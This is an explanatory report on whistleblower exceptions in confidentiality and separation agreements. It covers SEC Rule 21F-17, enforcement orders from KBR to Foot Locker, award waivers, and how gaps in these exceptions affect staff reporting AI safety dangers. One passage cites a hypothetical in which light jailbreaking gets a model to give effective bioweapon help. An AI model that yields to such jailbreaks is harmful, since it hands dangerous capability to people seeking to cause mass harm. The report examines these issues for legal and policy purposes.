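# Whistleblower exceptions in AI developers' confidentiality clauses and which safety reports they cover

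## What a confidentiality clause forbids and what a whistleblower exception restores

A confidentiality clause is a contract term that forbids current and former employees to disclose a company's non-public information. In the United States, the clause usually comes with an exception, called a carve-out, that lets staff report wrongdoing to the authorities. Company lawyers drafted most of these exceptions with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in mind. The SEC is the federal agency that regulates the market in shares and other investments, and it has penalized companies whose contracts discouraged people from contacting it. Staff at AI developers sign the same kind of contract, but some of them want to report a dangerous model rather than a fraud on investors, and they may want to report it to an authority in Sacramento, Brussels or London.

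### What an AI employee signs

Employees sign the confidentiality clause when they are hired, and how much it forbids depends on how it defines confidential information. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, by former OpenAI employee Saunders, distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information. Trade secrets are information about how a system works that another organization could use to copy it. Confidential information is anything non-public about the company, including internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. An engineer who tells an outsider that colleagues skipped a safety test probably reveals no trade secret, but still breaches a clause that defines confidential information this broadly.

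Many contracts also include a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company even when the critic reveals no secret. When an employee leaves, the company may offer severance pay or another benefit in exchange for signing a separation agreement that repeats the confidentiality and non-disparagement promises. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), reports that Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares already earned) by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement terms.

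Companies have good reasons to want secrecy. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research group LawAI, points out that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a rival's model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) by hiring one person with access to them. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. Even the AI company staff who campaigned against these contracts in 2024 accepted that trade secrets deserve protection. But a clause with no exception forbids telling anyone outside the company, so it prohibits a confidential letter to a regulator just as it prohibits a leak to a competitor.

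### The parts of a carve-out

An invented clause, shorter than most real ones, shows what a drafter has to decide:

> Employee shall not disclose Confidential Information to anyone outside the Company. This paragraph does not stop Employee from reporting a possible violation of federal law to any federal agency. Employee may do so without telling the Company, and may keep any award the agency pays. If another agreement or policy conflicts with this paragraph, this paragraph governs.

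The clause permits an "Employee" to speak. Contractors hired to attack the model in search of weaknesses, and people who left last year, are covered only if a definition elsewhere extends the term to them.

The exception covers only reports to "any federal agency", which includes the SEC and the Department of Commerce. A tester who writes to a state attorney general, the European Union's AI Office or the UK AI Security Institute is outside the exception, however serious the matter.

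The subject-matter limit sets what the report must be about, here "a possible violation of federal law". The word "possible" means the employee does not have to be right. But the word "violation" excludes dangers that break no federal law, even when the employee reports them to a permitted recipient.

Companies have most obviously gone wrong on procedure. The invented clause lets the employee report "without telling the Company". A prior-notice requirement does the opposite, and the SEC's first case of this kind, against the contractor KBR in 2015, concerned a term of that sort. The verb matters too. *SEC Expands Enforcement of Whistleblower Impeding Rule to Confidentiality Agreements*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes an exception that let people respond to a regulator's inquiry. The SEC objected that it did not let them approach the regulator first, as whistleblowers normally do.

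Contract terms can also make reporting cost the employee money. Some agencies pay for successful tips, and an award waiver makes the employee give up that payment while formally keeping the right to report. Practical Law's *Expert Q&A* (2023), an interview with three employment lawyers, lists other costly terms that have drawn SEC action. One is liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance that the employee owes for a breach. Another makes severance conditional on a statement that the employee has filed no complaint with any agency. An exception for future reports doesn't fix that term, because an employee who has already reported must either lie or lose the severance.

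An employee may be subject to an offer letter, a confidentiality agreement, a separation agreement and a code of conduct, and it may be unclear which prevails if they conflict. A whistleblower exception in the code of conduct does not necessarily override a flat prohibition in the separation agreement. The final sentence of the invented clause addresses this, but a later agreement with a term replacing all earlier ones could make the exception uncertain again.

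A drafter can avoid all six decisions by writing "except as permitted by law". This general savings wording may be accurate, but it leaves employees to work out who may say what to whom, when they need the contract to make that clear.

### Terms that no court would enforce

LawAI notes that US courts occasionally refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce non-disclosure agreements against legitimate whistleblowers, but that the agreements can still be a powerful deterrent. Employees have to decide whether to report before any judge has ruled, usually without a lawyer, while their employer has several lawyers.

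A well-advised company might use a contract term it knows to be invalid because, according to the legal scholar Charles Sullivan, the term is useful anyway. The other party may not realize that the term is invalid, or may be unwilling to pay to prove it. Sullivan finds the problem especially serious in employment contracts.

The best evidence that such terms change behavior comes from noncompete clauses, which forbid a departing employee to work for a rival. Evan Starr testified to the US Senate that these clauses remain common in states that do not enforce them, and that even unenforceable ones appear to limit movement between jobs. An empirical study reviewed in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, had a similar result. It also found that telling employees the law may make them more willing to look for work elsewhere, although the reviewer cautions that other things could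 still hold them back.

The evidence on noncompetes is only an imperfect analogy for confidentiality clauses. Invalid clauses may well deter whistleblowers more strongly, because someone who ignores an invalid noncompete gets a new job, while someone who ignores an invalid confidentiality clause to report a danger often gets only trouble. Nobody in these sources has measured the effect on whistleblowers directly.

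When it adopted its whistleblower rules, the SEC (2011) reasoned that an attempt to enforce a confidentiality agreement could inhibit reports "even when such an agreement would be legally unenforceable". It has since applied that reasoning to the wording of contracts alone. The law firm Jenner & Block notes in *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep* that in September 2024 the agency penalized seven companies without finding that any of them had enforced the terms, or that any employee had kept quiet because of them.

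### Rule 21F-17(a) and the award program

The rule behind those penalties is Rule 21F-17(a), printed in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. It provides that "No person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. The ban expressly covers enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to, with an exception for certain agreements that protect information from a lawyer's representation of a client. If an employee has contacted SEC staff, Rule 21F-17(b) allows the staff to talk to that employee without first asking the company's lawyers for consent.

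The rule grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which added a whistleblower section to the main federal statute on securities trading. That section requires the SEC to pay people who voluntarily supply original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The total award is between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected, so if a case brings in $10 million, the whistleblower receives between $1 million and $3 million, or shares it with any others who qualify.

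The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips that year (roughly 12,000 of them from the same two individuals) and more than $60 million in awards to 48 people. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million for fiscal 2026. These sums explain why the SEC treats an award waiver as an obstacle to reporting and not as a private bargain about money. Congress chose to encourage people to come forward by paying them, and a contract that waives the award removes that incentive.

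The rule's phrase "no person" is broad and does not require a company to be listed on a stock exchange, which matters for privately held AI developers. Practical Law points to a 2023 settlement with a privately held company of about 236 employees, in which the documents did not connect the offending contract to any securities transaction. The SEC has also used the rule against agreements with customers and investors, not just those between employers and staff.

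The rule also protects communication with only one agency, and only about possible violations of securities law. An employee of an AI developer can use it to report that the company lied to investors about its safety testing, but it doesn't protect an employee who tells a different agency that the testing was bad.

Some lawyers have also questioned whether the SEC had the authority to adopt the rule, since the statute requires awards for whistleblowers and bans retaliation against them but doesn't expressly ban impeding them. The SEC relied on its general power to make rules that carry out the statute's purposes. In *Still More On Whether The SEC Exceeded Its Authority*, the law firm Allen Matkins found one decision on the point, in which a federal court in New York rejected the challenge.

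### A ban on restrictive contracts and a ban on retaliation

An employer retaliates when it dismisses, demotes or harasses someone for reporting. The Dodd-Frank Act itself forbids retaliation, and it lets an employee fired for a protected report to the SEC sue in federal court for reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal costs.

Rule 21F-17(a) addresses an earlier stage, when the employee is still deciding whether to report. Suppose an engineer reads the confidentiality agreement, concludes that reporting would breach it, and says nothing. The company has not fired or demoted anyone, so the engineer has no retaliation claim. The agreement has still prevented the report, and only a ban on restrictive terms deals with that. However, the employee cannot bring a case under the rule, because only the SEC can, according to Practical Law.

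A company whose confidentiality clause has an exemplary whistleblower exception can still dismiss a person who relies on it. The exception means the report didn't breach the contract, but whether the dismissal was lawful depends on a retaliation statute or the state's general employment law. The Whistleblowing International Network's policy brief *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* therefore recommends that any AI whistleblower law include both a ban on policies that prevent disclosure to the government and a separate ban on retaliation against people who disclose.

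### Dangers that break no law

Both kinds of protection usually depend on a violation of some law, but a serious AI danger may not break one. In an example from LawAI, internal tests show that a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around a model's safeguards) gets the model to give extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and a tester wants to warn the government. Unless the release breaks some law or regulation, the tester has a lawful-but-dangerous report, meaning one about a serious danger that breaks no existing law.

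Protections that look strong do not apply in that situation. California's general whistleblower statute, which LawAI considers the most important one for staff at these companies, protects reports of violations of law. A federal statute gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. The invented carve-out does not protect the tester either, because it is also limited to violations of law.

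In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), that ordinary whistleblower protections deal with illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried them were "not yet regulated". Each new AI safety law turns some lawful dangers into violations, and a legislature can also protect warnings directly. California has done so in its 2025 AI law, SB 53, which protects employees who flag catastrophic risks even when no specific law has been broken (coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S., 2025).

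An employee can sometimes find a legal violation connected to the danger. If the company told investors that it would never release such a dangerous model, the tester may be able to report a securities violation. But a machine-learning engineer would then have to do a legal analysis before giving a warning, and describe a possible weapon as a misstatement to shareholders.

Every case therefore raises two separate questions: whether the clause allows this person to make this report to this recipient, and whether the law allows it regardless of the clause. The invented clause plainly forbids LawAI's tester from making the report. Whether the law allows it anyway depends on where the tester works, whom the tester tells and how large the danger is.

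## Prior notice and consent in the KBR order and later cases

KBR, a Houston engineering company, ran internal investigations when employees complained of illegal or unethical conduct. Investigators had each witness sign a standard confidentiality statement at the start of the interview. According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of KBR, Inc.* (2015), the statement barred witnesses from discussing "any particulars regarding this interview and the subject matter discussed during the interview" unless the company's Law Department authorized it first. Anyone who broke the rule risked discipline "up to and including termination of employment".

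The ban covered both the interview and its subject matter. An accountant who found false invoices, complained internally and then signed the statement would have needed a company lawyer's permission to tell anyone else about the invoices. KBR probably did not write the statement with the SEC in mind, because it had used the same text before Rule 21F-17 took effect in August 2011. Company policy did not require the statement, which was enclosed in the investigators' manual.

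The SEC found that the statement's wording alone was a violation, because employees needed the Law Department's permission to speak and could lose their jobs for speaking without it. The SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from contacting its staff, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce it. KBR settled on April 1, 2015 for $130,000, without admitting or denying the findings. It also agreed to try to contact the US employees who had signed the statement since August 2011 and tell them they needed no permission to approach the government. When the SEC (2015) announced the case, its first over restrictive language in confidentiality agreements, its enforcement director objected to "pre-notification requirements". KBR's form went further than requiring notice, because the Law Department could refuse permission.

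### The wording KBR adopted

KBR added a passage to the form as a remedial step, and the SEC quoted it in the order. The passage presumably became a template because other lawyers could read it as wording the agency had accepted.

The passage begins "Nothing in this Confidentiality Statement prohibits me", so the exception applies only to that document. An employee who had also signed a separation agreement would need a separate exception in that agreement.

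The employee may report only "possible violations of federal law or regulation". This limit works like the one in the invented clause discussed earlier, except that "regulation" expressly adds agencies' rules to statutes. It does not cover violations of state or foreign law, or dangers that break no rule. KBR had little reason to worry about either gap, since it was settling with a federal agency over interviews about misconduct, but an AI developer that copies the sentence will have the same gaps in its own clause.

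The passage permits reports to "any governmental agency or entity". It gives as examples the Department of Justice, the SEC, Congress and the inspectors general, who act as watchdogs inside federal agencies. All of these are federal, but the general phrase isn't limited to federal bodies, so a state attorney general seems to qualify as long as the report concerns federal law.

The employee may also make "other disclosures that are protected under the whistleblower provisions" of federal law. If Congress passed a statute protecting warnings about AI, this general savings wording would cover those warnings without an amendment to the contract.

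The passage ends by saying that the employee does not need "the prior authorization of the Law Department" and need not tell the company about a report afterwards. Read very literally, this removes any requirement for prior consent or later notice, but removes a requirement for prior notice only by implication. KBR surely meant to remove all three. The passage does not mention whistleblower awards or handing over documents.

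### BlueLinx, Guggenheim Securities and Activision Blizzard

Over the next eight years, the SEC raised the same kind of objection against the Atlanta building products distributor BlueLinx, the New York broker-dealer Guggenheim Securities, and the video game publisher Activision Blizzard.

| Company | Document | What the person had to do | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KBR, 2015 | Witness statement | Get consent before any disclosure | $130,000, for this charge alone |
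| BlueLinx, 2016 | Severance agreements | Give notice before a disclosure, or in some versions get written consent | $265,000, covering an award waiver as well |
| Guggenheim Securities, 2021 | Compliance manual and training | Get consent before contacting a regulator | $208,912, for this charge alone |
| Activision Blizzard, 2023 | Separation agreements | Give notice after a request from the SEC | $35 million, covering a separate charge as well |

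The SEC's order *In the Matter of BlueLinx Holdings Inc* (2016) quotes several forms of severance agreement that BlueLinx used. One allowed a departing employee to disclose confidential information only when "compelled by law and after notice to BlueLinx". Others required the company's written consent unless the law or a legal process compelled the disclosure. In mid-2013 BlueLinx added a confidentiality clause to the letter that most departing non-managers signed. The clause required them to give the Legal Department prompt written notice if the law compelled a disclosure.

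These exceptions all covered only compelled disclosure, such as under a subpoena, so the confidentiality clauses did not permit a voluntary report to the SEC even with notice. The 2013 revision added a sentence elsewhere that let employees file a charge with the SEC if the law required the company to allow it, but made them give up any award. The SEC still objected because BlueLinx had not expressly exempted disclosures to the SEC from the notice requirement. About 160 people signed agreements with the 2013 terms.

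The agency did not divide the $265,000 between the notice term and the award waiver. Its press release, *Company Paying Penalty for Violating Key Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2016), focuses mainly on the waiver, so the notice term may account for the smaller share.

BlueLinx's replacement wording is broader than KBR's in ways that matter for reports about AI. It lets employees file a charge or complaint with "any other federal, state or local governmental agency", hand over documents, communicate without notice and keep an award. It also drops the requirement that the report concern a violation. The wording protects an employee's ability to communicate with agencies "or otherwise participate in any investigation", and a company could argue that "otherwise" limits the protection to communications within an investigation. The more natural reading lets the employee write to an agency that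 has not opened one.

Guggenheim Securities put its restriction in a compliance manual that employees acknowledged when hired and every year after. The SEC (2021) found that from at least April 2016 until July 2020, the manual "strictly prohibited" employees from initiating contact with any regulator without approval from the Legal or Compliance Department. The section had originally dealt with inquiries from regulators, and someone at the firm extended it to contact initiated by employees.

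The firm's parent company had a good exception in its code of conduct, which also bound Guggenheim's staff. Since July 2016 the code had provided that no company policy or agreement stopped anyone from reporting a possible violation of law to the government, with or without notice. But under the manual, staff had to follow the more restrictive policy where the two differed, unless explicitly directed otherwise. A lawyer could argue that the parent's exception was such a direction, but the SEC still found a violation. A salesperson deciding whether to call a regulator should not have to resolve that argument first.

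Guggenheim's new text resembles KBR's but improves on it in two ways. It covers possible violations of "law or regulation" without the word "federal". It also says that nobody has to tell the firm that they intend to make a report or have made one, which closes the small gap in KBR's wording about notice before a report.

Activision Blizzard's term was the mildest of the four. According to the SEC's February 2023 order, the company's separation agreements from 2016 to 2021 required former employees to notify the company if SEC staff asked them for information. The $35 million penalty is a poor measure of how seriously the SEC took that term, because it also settled a charge that the company lacked proper controls for collecting and assessing complaints of workplace misconduct, and the SEC gave no separate figure for the notice requirement.

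### Why a duty to notify impedes a report

A notice requirement leaves employees free to report, but it reveals to the company who is reporting. The SEC reasoned that BlueLinx's departing employees had to choose between identifying themselves to the company as whistleblowers and possibly losing their severance pay. Congress meant the whistleblower program to offer confidentiality as well as money and protection from retaliation, but an employee who has to tell the Legal Department loses that confidentiality before the SEC can provide it.

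Notice also gives the employer time to act. BlueLinx's letter required notice early enough for the company "to seek an appropriate protective order", meaning a court order limiting the disclosure. That is reasonable when a third party's lawsuit threatens to expose trade secrets. But when the recipient is an agency investigating the company, managers can use that time to find out what the employee knows, cut off access to files or prepare the other witnesses.

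Activision Blizzard's requirement applied later in the process, after the SEC had found the person. The company would still have learned that an inquiry existed and whom the investigators wanted to interview. A former employee who expects the company to hear about a call from the SEC may well decline to take it.

For an AI tester with a safety concern, the time that prior notice gives the company may matter more than the fact that it identifies the tester. Suppose a company plans to release a model on Friday and the tester must notify its lawyers on Monday, before reporting to an agency. The company could release the model before the agency has read the report.

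### The case against the settled orders

The obvious objection to these cases is that the SEC punished companies for terms that hadn't stopped anyone from contacting it. In the KBR, Guggenheim and Activision Blizzard orders, the SEC said it knew of no one the terms had stopped. It made no such statement about BlueLinx, but the law firm Goodwin noted in *SEC Enforcement Expands Scope of Prohibited Provisions in Employment-Related Agreements* (2016) that there was no evidence BlueLinx had tried to enforce its terms.

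The orders are also weak as legal authority. All four companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, and no judge had to agree with the SEC's reading of the rule. A company facing a penalty of $130,000 may pay it because going to court would cost more. Its silence afterwards is weak evidence that it agreed with the SEC, because the agency used to settle such cases only with companies that promised not to deny its allegations publicly. *SEC Rescinds Policy Regarding Denials of Settlements in Enforcement Actions* (SEC, 2026) announced the end of that policy on May 18, 2026.

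Allen Matkins adds a textual argument to the doubts about the SEC's authority. The statute forbids an "employer" to retaliate, whereas the rule applies to every "person". The firm also calls the rule's verb "impede", which does not appear in the statute, "impossibly broad".

The lack of known victims is weak evidence that KBR's form deterred nobody. An employee frightened into silence by a contract doesn't contact the SEC, so the agency would probably find no victims whether the terms had deterred nobody or fifty people. This weakens the objection, but the SEC still had no way to show that the form had stopped anyone from reporting to it.

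### The rule in court

One company, the online memorabilia business Collector's Coffee, did fight the SEC's claims. The SEC sued it and its founder, Mykalai Kontilai, for fraud in 2019, alleging that Kontilai had taken $6.1 million of investors' cash for personal use. The SEC later added a claim under Rule 21F-17.

That claim was based on two agreements with unhappy investors. In 2015 the company bought back some investors' shares on condition that they not contact government agencies to prompt an investigation. In 2017 it settled a lawsuit by two other investors, who promised not to initiate communications with the SEC or any other regulator, though the agreement allowed them to answer a subpoena.

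Unlike the KBR line of cases, the SEC's allegations, as summarized in magistrate judge Gorenstein's (2021) *Report and Recommendation*, involve people whom a contract apparently did keep quiet. When SEC lawyers contacted the investors' lawyer, he told them that the agreement "prevented his clients from speaking to SEC staff voluntarily". According to Kramer Levin's *SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Not Restricted to Employee Whistleblowers*, the investors later responded to an SEC subpoena, and the company sued them for breach of the agreement. It sued even though the agreement had an express exception for subpoenas.

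The defendants argued that the SEC had no authority to protect investors, because the statute was about employees. District Judge Victor Marrero rejected this argument in July 2021. Congress had defined a whistleblower as "any individual". The ban on retaliation covers only employees, but Marrero found no sign that Congress meant to limit the rest of the program to them. The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects suing as a form of expression. Marrero answered that nobody has a First Amendment right to enforce an illegal contract term in court.

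In November 2021, the judge in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc. et al* (Marrero, 2021) ruled for the SEC on this claim without a trial. The judge relied on the undisputed facts that the defendants had made agreements expressly barring investors from communicating with the SEC, and that they had sued over such a communication and told other investors about the suit.

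Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) nevertheless wrote in May 2026 that every SEC action of this kind had ended in a settlement, leaving no court decision on whether the challenged wording impedes whistleblowers. That overlooks Collector's Coffee, but there is still no court decision on cases like KBR's, in which a company has a restrictive term and has not acted on it. Marrero treated the agreements and the lawsuit together as actions to impede, and did not have to decide whether the agreements alone would have been enough. The 2017 agreement also named the SEC and barred the investors from initiating contact with it about the dispute, which is much closer to the core of what the rule prohibits than a duty to notify the Legal Department.

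The ruling on the SEC's authority could also face a new challenge under *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The federal appeals court that covers New York applied that decision against the SEC in *SEC v. Amah* in 2026. According to the National Law Review, the appeals court set aside a finding of liability because the trial court had apparently accepted the agency's reading of a definition without checking it.

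Marrero's ruling looks stronger than the one in *Amah*. It rested on his own reading of the statute's text and purpose, and Congress had expressly authorized the SEC to make rules "necessary or appropriate to implement" the whistleblower section. But the defendants argued their case badly. Gorenstein called their argument about the rule "hopelessly unclear" and assumed the SEC had adopted the rule properly. A well-advised company could argue the point about the word "impede" much more forcefully.

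### Evidence on people who sign

Whether unused terms deter anyone is partly an empirical question, and the closest research concerns other contracts and other kinds of speech. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), by Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara, uses a survey of about 11,500 people in the US labor force to compare workers with and without noncompete clauses, both in states whose courts enforce the clauses and in states whose courts don't. Workers who had signed the clauses changed jobs less, and moved to competitors less, in both groups of states.

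The survey also suggests that the effect arises when a competitor makes an offer. Workers with noncompetes searched for jobs and received offers at about the same rate as others, but they often cited the clause as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer, even where no court would have enforced it. Those who thought a lawsuit was likely were more inclined to cite it.

This supports the SEC's view that a contract term can have an effect without being enforced. But employers do not assign noncompetes at random, so some of the difference between workers may come from their jobs. The reasons for declining an offer are also self-reported.

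Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Starr studied silence more directly in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022). They compared Glassdoor reviews of employers before and after laws in California, Illinois and New Jersey stopped employers from using nondisclosure agreements to conceal certain unlawful conduct. Workers posted more negative information about their employers after the laws took effect, apparently because the agreements had deterred them from sharing some of it.

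That study has the advantage of following a change in the law, instead of only comparing people who signed with people who didn't. However, the laws changed what employers could enforce and attracted publicity, so the result can't show how much a term deters people when it was already unenforceable. An anonymous review is also much less risky than a signed report to a federal agency. The SEC's prediction that restrictive wording reduces the number of tips it receives is therefore plausible, but the size of the reduction is unknown.

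If people stay quiet because they expect their employer to sue or dismiss them, the notices that KBR and BlueLinx agreed to send to past signers may have done more good than the penalties.

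## Waivers of whistleblower awards from Health Net to Foot Locker

A separation agreement can let former employees report to any agency without notifying the company or getting its consent, yet still discourage them from reporting by making them waive any whistleblower award. The SEC first penalized such waivers in August 2016, when it settled with BlueLinx and, days later, with the California health insurer Health Net.

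### How a general release hides the waiver

An employee who accepts severance pay usually signs a general release, which gives up all legal claims against the company. Companies use it mainly to end disputes about dismissal, discrimination and pay. They can't stop people from taking a complaint to an agency, so they commonly permit the complaint but have the employee give up any money it brings in. A hypothetical clause might say that the employee "may take part in any agency proceeding but waives any recovery or personal benefit from it".

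Waiving "any recovery or personal benefit" is reasonable for a discrimination claim, because the severance has already paid for the employee's loss. An SEC award is payment for information, and the SEC, not the company, pays it, so the company saves nothing when an employee waives it. But the phrase is broad enough to include the award, even if the lawyer who copied it was thinking only about discrimination.

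The SEC's order *In the Matter of IDEX Corporation* (2024) quotes a clause used by the industrial manufacturer. It lets the departing employee keep every right "that cannot be waived under law", including the right to take part in an investigation, but in the same sentence the employee agrees to "disclaim and waive any right to share or participate in any monetary award". The SEC's order *In the Matter of Acadia Healthcare Company, Inc* (2024) quotes the identical passage, and Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *SEC Penalizes Seven Companies for Requiring Employees to Waive Rights* (2024) quotes it, with one word added, from the fashion company a.k.a. Brands. The three unrelated companies were probably using versions of the same template.

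The waiver may also be in a document that the employee has not yet signed. Some severance and incentive agreements at the credit bureau TransUnion required senior employees to sign a separate release after they left, and that release contained the waiver, according to BCLP's *SEC again cracks down on companies that restrict whistleblowers* (2024).

### Health Net, BlackRock and Monolith

Health Net added its waiver deliberately. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Health Net, Inc* (2016) describes how the company revised its release in August 2011, after the SEC had adopted Rule 21F-17. The new text made departing employees give up "the right to file an application for award" under the section of the securities statute that created the whistleblower program. About 600 people signed it.

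In June 2013 Health Net deleted that phrase and added a sentence, borrowed from the rule, that nothing in the release should "impede the employee from communicating directly with" a government regulator. But it kept a general waiver of any individual monetary recovery from a proceeding based on the employee's communication with an agency. The SEC found that both versions violated the rule. Health Net dropped the remaining waiver in October 2015 and settled for $340,000.

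The asset manager BlackRock paid the same amount in January 2017. The SEC's *In the Matter of BlackRock, Inc* (2017) quotes an agreement in which departing employees waived "incentives for reporting of misconduct", including those under the Dodd-Frank Act, for conduct before they signed. The agreement did not forbid them to contact the SEC. Between October 2011 and March 2016, 1,067 people signed it. BlackRock then removed the waiver in a routine review, before SEC staff contacted the company. The SEC gave BlackRock credit for this but still imposed a penalty.

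The SEC didn't accept general savings language as a cure for Health Net's or BlackRock's waiver. Health Net's 2013 waiver applied "to the maximum extent permitted by law", and BlackRock's had almost the same phrase, so a lawyer could argue that the clauses waived nothing if the law forbids waiving an award.

Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, used vaguer wording. According to the National Law Review, its separation agreements let former employees take part in government investigations but not recover "money damages or other individual legal or equitable relief" awarded by an agency. The clause doesn't mention whistleblower awards, and payment for a tip is arguably not "relief", but the SEC treated the clause as an award waiver. Monolith used the agreements from February 2020 until March 2023 and agreed to pay $225,000. The SEC (2023) said this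 amount took account of Monolith's remedial steps, including a notice to the former employees who had signed.

### Whether losing an award impedes a report

The SEC objects to waivers because they remove an incentive Congress created. The Health Net order supports this objection by quoting a 2010 Senate committee report, which called the minimum payout "a critical component" for people deciding whether to take "the enormous risk of blowing the whistle".

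In a hypothetical case, an accountant expects that reporting a fraud will cost $300,000 in lost earnings and sees a one-in-four chance of a $2 million award. The award is worth $500,000 on average, so the accountant would expect to gain $200,000 by reporting. With the waiver, the accountant would expect to lose $300,000. The contract still permits the report, but someone who cannot afford that loss probably won't make it.

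One objection is that the rule forbids impeding communication, and a person who has waived an award can still communicate. A commentator in the National Law Review argued that the SEC had stretched an already overbroad rule by treating the waiver itself as an impediment. Based on the rule's wording, this objection is stronger here than it was against KBR, because KBR's witnesses needed permission to speak, while a former BlackRock employee could call the SEC without anyone at BlackRock knowing.

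The SEC has the better argument about purpose, and "impede" can mean hinder as well as block. But removing an incentive to report is not obviously the same as hindering a report. The Collector's Coffee ruling doesn't settle this question, because the investors in that case had promised not to approach the SEC at all. An AI developer that fought an award-waiver case in court would have a real chance of winning on this point.

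### Seven companies in one day

On September 9, 2024, the SEC announced settlements with seven listed companies that had used award waivers. Davis Polk's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* points out that the SEC objected to the waivers even though the agreements expressly preserved the right to file a charge with an agency. The agreement counts and penalties below come from BCLP, and the last column is each penalty divided by the number of agreements.

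| Company | Agreements with an award waiver | Other agreements at issue | Penalty | Per agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acadia Healthcare | 98 | 56 barring complaints to agencies | $1,386,000 | $9,000 |
| AppFolio | 3 | 68 with consultants | $692,250 | $9,750 |
| a.k.a. Brands | 40 | 1 barring complaints to agencies | $399,750 | $9,750 |
| TransUnion | 29 | 3 with consultants | $312,000 | $9,750 |
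| LSB Industries | 16 | None | $156,000 | $9,750 |
| IDEX | 3 | None | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Smart for Life | 2 | None | $19,500 | $9,750 |

Five of the seven penalties come to exactly $9,750 per agreement, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Acadia's rate may be slightly lower because it had begun correcting its templates before SEC staff contacted it. IDEX's rate is higher, apparently because of a minimum penalty of $75,000. If so, Smart for Life was presumably penalized less than the minimum because it was nearly out of money. Its latest accounts showed $8,890 in cash.

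If that reading is right, the SEC penalized companies as heavily for taking away an award as for much harsher terms. AppFolio's 68 consulting agreements prohibited contractors from volunteering information about the business to government agencies and required them to tell the company about any disclosure required by law. Some of Acadia's agreements went further, making employees promise not to file complaints about past events and, if an agency took up a complaint anyway, to ask the agency to withdraw.

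Davis Polk notes that the SEC had not previously applied the rule to consulting agreements. This may be the most useful part of the September cases for AI developers, since the people who test models for dangerous abilities are often outside contractors. A company that has fixed its employment contracts may have left the old terms in these testers' agreements, which different lawyers often review.

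### Foot Locker

The shoe retailer Foot Locker included a waiver of whistleblower awards in its separation agreements from at least July 2020 to June 2024. About 148 people signed, including senior executives and employees in finance, legal, supply chain and operations, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026). Finance and legal staff are the most likely to see a securities violation.

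Foot Locker had several templates, all with the same waiver. It preserved the employee's right to file a charge or take part in an investigation, and named the SEC, the Department of Justice and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The next sentence waived "any award of monetary or other benefits" resulting from the charge or proceeding, along with "any other legal or equitable relief whatsoever". The waiver applied whether the employee or someone else had brought the charge, "unless this Agreement and General Release is invalidated".

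That last condition could mislead an employee into thinking that the waiver binds until someone gets the whole agreement set aside. An employee who succeeded in doing so might have to return the severance.

Foot Locker began to remove the waiver in March 2024, before SEC staff contacted it about the issue, but it missed some templates, which kept the waiver until June. Law firms disagree about whether the removal was complete before the SEC made contact. The legal blog Regulatory Oversight says it was, whereas Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) puts the contact in June 2024 and says some templates changed only then. The order confirms only that the removal had started before the contact, which it does not date. It also credits Foot Locker with steps taken promptly after the contact, which fits Debevoise's version a little better.

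The company settled on May 22, 2026, for $148,000. The SEC knew of no attempt to enforce the waiver and nobody who had stayed silent because of it. By then Foot Locker had no listed shares of its own, since Dick's Sporting Goods had bought it in September 2025. Unlike Health Net and BlackRock, Foot Locker did not have to agree to contact the people who had signed, and the order doesn't mention any notice to them. Some of the 148 may therefore still believe they can't collect an award.

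Debevoise calls Foot Locker the first case of this kind since January 2025, and the first under Paul Atkins, the SEC chair appointed by President Trump. Regulatory Oversight sees clear continuity with the SEC under the previous chair, Gary Gensler, who brought many such cases. That is right on the law, since commissions under three presidents have treated an award waiver as a violation even when the contract permits reporting and nobody has enforced the waiver.

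The evidence of continuing effort is weaker. If Debevoise has the date right, the new leadership finished an inquiry that began under Gensler. The 2024 penalties already followed a formula, at almost ten times Foot Locker's rate of $1,000 per agreement, though Debevoise suggests that Foot Locker's penalty may point to a more formulaic approach. Acadia had also started its corrections before the SEC made contact, and still paid $9,000 per agreement. A large AI developer with 500 offending agreements would pay $500,000 at Foot Locker's rate, which would matter to it only as bad publicity.

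### Awards and reports about AI

An award waiver can reduce the incentive to report only if whoever receives the report pays awards. Freshfields' *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026) lists the main US federal award programs, which are run by the SEC; the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives; the Internal Revenue Service; FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that handles money laundering; and the Department of Justice, whose pilot program covers corporate crimes that the others do not. These programs typically pay a percentage of the penalties or other money that the government recovers.

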